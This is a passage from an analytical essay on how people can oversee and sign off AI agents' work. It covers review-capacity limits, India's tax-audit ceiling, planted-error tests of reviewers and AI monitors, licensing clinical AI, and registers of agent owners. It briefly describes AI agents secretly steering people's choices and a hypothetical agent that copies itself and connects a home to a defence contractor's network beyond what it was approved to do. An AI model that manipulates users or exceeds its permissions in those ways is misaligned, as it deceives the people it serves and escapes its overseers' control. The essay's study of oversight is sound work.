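Ruiz could instead read a list of the agents' assumptions in the morning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another study, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects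 because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Ruiz could avoid this by writing down in advance what would make her reject the design, such as too small a margin against sliding when the groundwater is at its highest recorded level.

Deciding first also protects her from being steered. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, cites a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time, though some might have chosen it anyway.

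Early involvement slows the agents somewhat and makes Ruiz a worse judge of her own assumptions. If she misreads the site investigation in the evening, she will probably use the same wrong groundwater level in her hand calculations. Auditors stay out of their clients' bookkeeping for a similar reason. A second engineer could check just the main assumptions, perhaps in half an hour, which is much less time than a second review of the whole design would take.

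### A ceiling on how much one person may sign

If Ruiz has 120 hours a month, she can check and sign eight wall designs at 14 hours each. If the agents produced 20 designs in one night, she would need 280 hours to check them. A company that wanted all 20 signed by the next evening would be asking her to certify designs she hadn't fully checked, however the certificates were worded.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts this as a condition for real review:

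V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items submitted in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. Hiring raises C, but if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

This is a theoretical argument about places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A construction company has an easier problem because it can tell its own agents to stop.

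There is some evidence that time pressure lowers quality. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

India has tried limiting how many tax audits an accountant can sign each year. Businesses above a certain size must have an accountant audit their accounts for tax purposes. In 1988 the tax authorities told the accountants' institute, ICAI, that some accountants were completing around 50 of these audits a month and that quality was suffering. The Supreme Court of India recounts in *Shaji Poulose v. Institute of Chartered Accountants of India* (2024) that ICAI then limited its members to 30 tax audits a year from 1989, 45 from 2007 and 60 from 2014.

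For a long time, ICAI relied on members to keep to the limit of 45 tax audits a year, and many didn't. The government's auditor found that 12,435 of the 65,898 accountants who had signed tax audits for one year, or 18.87%, had exceeded it. One had signed 2,471, which would allow about 49 minutes for each audit over 250 eight-hour days. ICAI could not count members' tax audits exactly until 2019, when it required a unique number on every report. It sent only 276 disciplinary notices over the earlier breaches.

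Accountants challenged ICAI's ceiling on tax audits as a restriction on their right to practise. A court in Madras had agreed with an earlier challenge, reasoning that accepting legitimate work could not be misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld the ceiling, and Verdictum's *SC Upholds ICAI Rule Limiting Number Of Tax Audits* quotes its view that such limits help to maintain quality and share out the work fairly. But the Court also quashed the disciplinary proceedings ICAI had already begun, according to Tax Heal's *CA can conduct only 60 Tax Audits, Supreme Court upholds ICAI’s regulation*.

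Under the old rule, a four-partner firm could sign 240 tax audits, and one partner could sign more than 60 of them (Rediff, *ICAI Limits Tax Audits to 60 Annually from 2026*). Since 1 April 2026, the numbering system has totalled each member's audits across all their firms and applied the limit of 60 when the member requests a number (ICAI, *FAQs on Ceiling for UDIN Generation under Tax Audit*).

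India's experience is good evidence that a ceiling needs a reliable count, but much weaker evidence that a ceiling improves the work, since neither the court's history nor ICAI's rules include a comparison of audit quality before and after the ceiling. Quality was also not the only motive, because sharing out the work protects the incomes of accountants with fewer clients.

For agent work, a limit on review hours would be better than a limit on signatures, because signing off on a garden wall should not count the same as signing off on a dam. Naito would estimate the load from features that anyone can count, such as pages. That could backfire if the agents shortened their calculations by leaving out steps that Ruiz needs. A company can also reduce the load by choosing its agents well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only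 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The ceiling is expensive because at 14 hours a design, checking 20 designs in a day would take 35 engineers working eight hours each. A company might reasonably reply that a quick review is enough because its agents make fewer mistakes than its engineers did. That may be true for a low garden wall, but the company should have to provide evidence before cutting the hours for a wall above a house.

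### Planted errors

Ruiz's employer could test whether she is checking designs by changing a number in some of them and seeing whether she notices. Pistillo and colleagues propose this for AI companies, where human reviewers are supposed to catch what automated monitors miss. They would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They would also give managers bad proposals from agents and count how many the managers reject.

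American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons projected onto their X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must test samples without knowing the correct results, and they face sanctions if they don't. Apollo has planted failures in records of agents' work to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

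PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes one such trial, in which Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Planted errors should therefore include missing loads as well as wrong numbers.

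Planted errors can also give signers a reason to check a very good agent. In the earlier example, the better agent made a catchable error in 1% of designs, so signing unread carried an expected loss of $1,000, while checking cost $4,000. Suppose the company plants an error in one design in 20. It knows who signed each one, so a signer who misses the error is certain to be caught. If M is the penalty for missing it, the signer checks when

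$1,000 + 0.05 × M > $4,000

or when M is more than $60,000. That is a large penalty, perhaps several months' suspension without pay. But without planted errors, the penalty for a real error would have to rise from $500,000 to more than $2 million to have the same effect.

Measuring how well one person checks is harder. If Ruiz caught 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If she checks eight designs a month and one in 20 has an error, she would need more than four years to encounter 20 errors. For big, slow jobs, the company could give each signer an occasional practice design with ten errors. It would have to make sure that nobody built a wall from one.

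People behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted errors to overstate how much reviewers normally catch. Signers might also learn to look for the kinds of errors their employer tends to plant. An outside body could vary the errors and keep them secret, though this would cost more.

### Evidence for any system relied on

Ruiz relied on an AI checker to search all 300 pages. Like a QP, she can defend that reliance only if she has continuing evidence that the checker works. Her file might show that the checker found 170 of 200 known errors in the company's earlier wall designs, along with the test date and model version.

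The vendor's results would not be enough. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the health economist Alon Bergman uses the Epic Sepsis Model to show that good results reported by a vendor do not guarantee good results for a hospital's own patients. Similarly, a checker might do badly on walls even if it did well on bridges.

AI companies rely on checks they have not fully tested. Each week, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity as possibly harmful. AI then filters and summarises them, and people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

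Testing takes a lot of work because somebody has to assemble the 200 errors and rerun the test whenever the model changes. Naito's more fundamental concern is that a checker that is only probably right needs checking itself, and so does whatever checks it. Tests with known answers can end this regress, at least for errors similar to those in the test, but they provide little evidence about how well a checker catches errors that nobody thought to include. Several different checkers would help, though even the combined AI reviewers in Litvak's test missed some omissions. Ruiz should therefore draw up her own list of loads and compare it with the agents' list.

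### A right to refuse without losing the job

The company may miss a deadline if Ruiz refuses to sign, and the manager who wants the wall built may also decide her bonus. Engineers, auditors and QPs face similar problems.

| Signer | Who pays | What protects the signer | What remains weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Often an employer | An employer cannot authorise an improper seal, and the engineer can point to the risk to their own licence | The employer can look for a more obliging engineer |
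| QP | Usually the manufacturer | The company cannot sell the batch without a QP's certification | The company can replace the QP |
| Auditor | The client | The auditor works for a separate firm, which regulators inspect | The firm may not want to lose the client's fees |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of what can go wrong. Enron paid the audit firm Arthur Andersen millions, Andersen signed its accounts, and both companies collapsed. Regulators left Boeing to do its own checks on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed. The Boeing case is closer to Ruiz's position, since she works for the company whose agents she is checking.

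NASA requires technical, managerial and financial independence for people who check software that astronauts' lives depend on. Ruiz could have her own tools and access to the original site data, report to someone who does not need the wall finished, and be paid from a budget that this person does not control. She would still not be fully independent, because the same company would employ her.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all companies building the most powerful AI systems pay into a common fund. An independent body would use the fund to pay supervisors with the power to stop certain actions. A similar fund could pay engineers who sign agents' designs, but an engineer from outside the company might know less about how its agents work and be harder to involve at the start of every job.

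A simpler protection would be to make refusals hard to hide. If Ruiz refused to sign because of the groundwater level, the company would have to give her written reasons to any other engineer it asked. A second engineer who ignored the problem could not then claim to have been unaware of it. Toyota goes further on its production lines, where any worker can stop the line and nobody may punish them for it.

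A right to refuse could also protect a signer who rejects good work out of excessive caution. The company could detect this by including sound designs in its tests and counting how many the signer rejects. Quiet retaliation is a harder problem. An employer forbidden to dismiss Ruiz might never promote her, and she would have difficulty proving why.

India's ceiling may have helped here too. The minutes of an ICAI meeting summarise a paper presented in Korea in 1989, which argued that a limit on audits reduces competition and makes auditors more willing to record objections. An auditor who already has as many clients as the rules allow has less reason to fear annoying one of them. This seems plausible, though the minutes include no data.

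### A public register and the power to remove signers

The house's owner should be able to look up Ruiz's certificate, see how many other designs she signed that month, and find out whether any board has disciplined her. An ICAI-style numbering system could provide most of this. It could also record how often she refused to sign. A signer who never refuses may be checking too little or may just work with very good agents, and her results on planted errors would help to show which.

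The register needs a body that can stop Ruiz from signing. State boards can already do this for engineers, but no such body exists for software and feasibility reports. A new body could begin without an entrance exam, letting anyone register and removing those who sign false certificates. This would avoid some of the old dispute over what a software engineer needs to know, but a newly registered signer might be incompetent.

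Somebody would have to pay for inspections, and ICAI's experience suggests that rules have little effect without them. Publishing names could also worsen the moral crumple zone if the public blamed Ruiz for an error she could not have found. The register should therefore show what she claimed to have checked, and the body should judge her by that claim and by the checks her job required.

### Licensing the AI system itself

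Some doctors and health policy researchers would rather license the AI than rely on a person to approve everything it does. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) makes this argument about clinical AI. The paper notes that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model that can discuss almost any illness doesn't fit that system well. Congress is considering a bill that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off.

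CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* describes a proposal under which a developer would get a licence for its base model, with a defined scope of practice and minimum performance standards. According to the summary in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, digital boards would then handle complaints and could put a model on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. The public could look up disciplined models. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for high-risk work, and developers would become liable as the AI acted more independently.

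Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed version in April 2026. The AI would first have to at least match the median recent human candidate's score on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, with doctors reviewing its cases. A licence would cover a limited job, such as taking patients' histories and recommending next steps without prescribing, and would have to be renewed every year or two. Current models would probably do well on the exam easily, so the supervised period seems much more informative.

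The idea has other supporters. According to Pearson's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*, Julia Hinkley of Penn LDI favours a federal digital licensing board, with the FDA assessing models before release and state medical boards continuing to oversee them. The editors of the journal that published Bressman's article were interested but cautious. In an editorial summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the idea a "clever thought experiment" and listed two difficulties: deciding who is responsible, and finding regulators with enough expertise.

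A state could instead license the company that operates the AI, as Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a policy institute, proposes. The company would get a two-year provisional licence and would need malpractice cover, a medical director, and a named official to certify its filings. The state would have to decide on an application within 90 days. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state legislators, has posted a draft version, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which would allow fines, probation, suspension and revocation.

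The Cicero Institute argues that doctor shortages already harm patients, so delay harms them too. This is a serious argument, particularly in places with no doctor. But the institute's bill caps some damages during the provisional period and requires a two-thirds vote of an advisory board before the state can materially restrict what licensed AI may do. The bill therefore makes it easier for companies to enter the market than for regulators to tighten the rules later. Bergman wants Congress to set the standard and would discourage states from certifying clinical competence themselves. Bressman accepts that states may experiment but wants them to set clear standards rather than leave this to developers.

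Suppose a state licensed the agents that designed Ruiz's wall, after they had completed 500 supervised designs. She would have far better evidence that they usually do good work, but the homeowner still would not know whether anyone had checked the groundwater level on this site. In discussing federal reviews of AI models, Bergman similarly argues that the clinical risk lies in how people deploy a model. A licence would also cover only the version that passed, and a developer may want to change the agents every few months.

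Suspending a model's licence could be a stronger threat than disciplining Ruiz, because it could stop the developer from selling the model to thousands of customers. Regulators might be reluctant to do it, though, since hospitals or builders that depended on the model would also have to stop work. Licensing seems most useful for large numbers of similar, fairly low-risk tasks, where average performance matters most and a person could not check each case.

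### A named owner for every agent

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. The agent would stop on that date unless someone renewed it. A separate system would log its actions so the agent could not edit its own record. They cite a survey, run for a company that sells control tools, in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work. Only a fifth had a set procedure for taking agents out of service.

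This takes far less work than signing each output, because the owner does not need to read everything the agent produces. It also covers actions that nobody would stop to sign, such as sending an email or searching a database. Rosenbacke and colleagues still want individual approval for consequential decisions, with a named person answerable for each one.

*How to Count AIs* agrees that the law must connect an agent's actions to a person, but shows how hard this could be. In its hypothetical example, a homeowner approves with one tap an AI agent's offer to improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

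Its solution is an "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. Every official action would need the A-corp's digital certificate, which would be traceable to the owners. Courts could take the entity's assets if it caused harm, which would give the agents a reason to obey the law. That incentive works only if agents try to keep resources for their goals, and A-corps would require new legislation. A simple register would be much easier to start with.

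For the retaining wall, the register might list the company's chief engineer as the owner of the design agents and permit them to read the site data and produce drawings, but not to send anything to the builder. If the agents sent the drawings anyway, everyone would know to ask the chief engineer. But the chief engineer could own 50 agents that produce thousands of designs a year, and the entry would not show whether anyone had checked the design for this wall.

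A company could register every agent but require signatures only on work like this wall, where a mistake could kill someone and a person can still check the decisions that matter. If it also required signatures on every email and minor drawing, Ruiz would not have time for the 14 hours of checking that give her signature its value.
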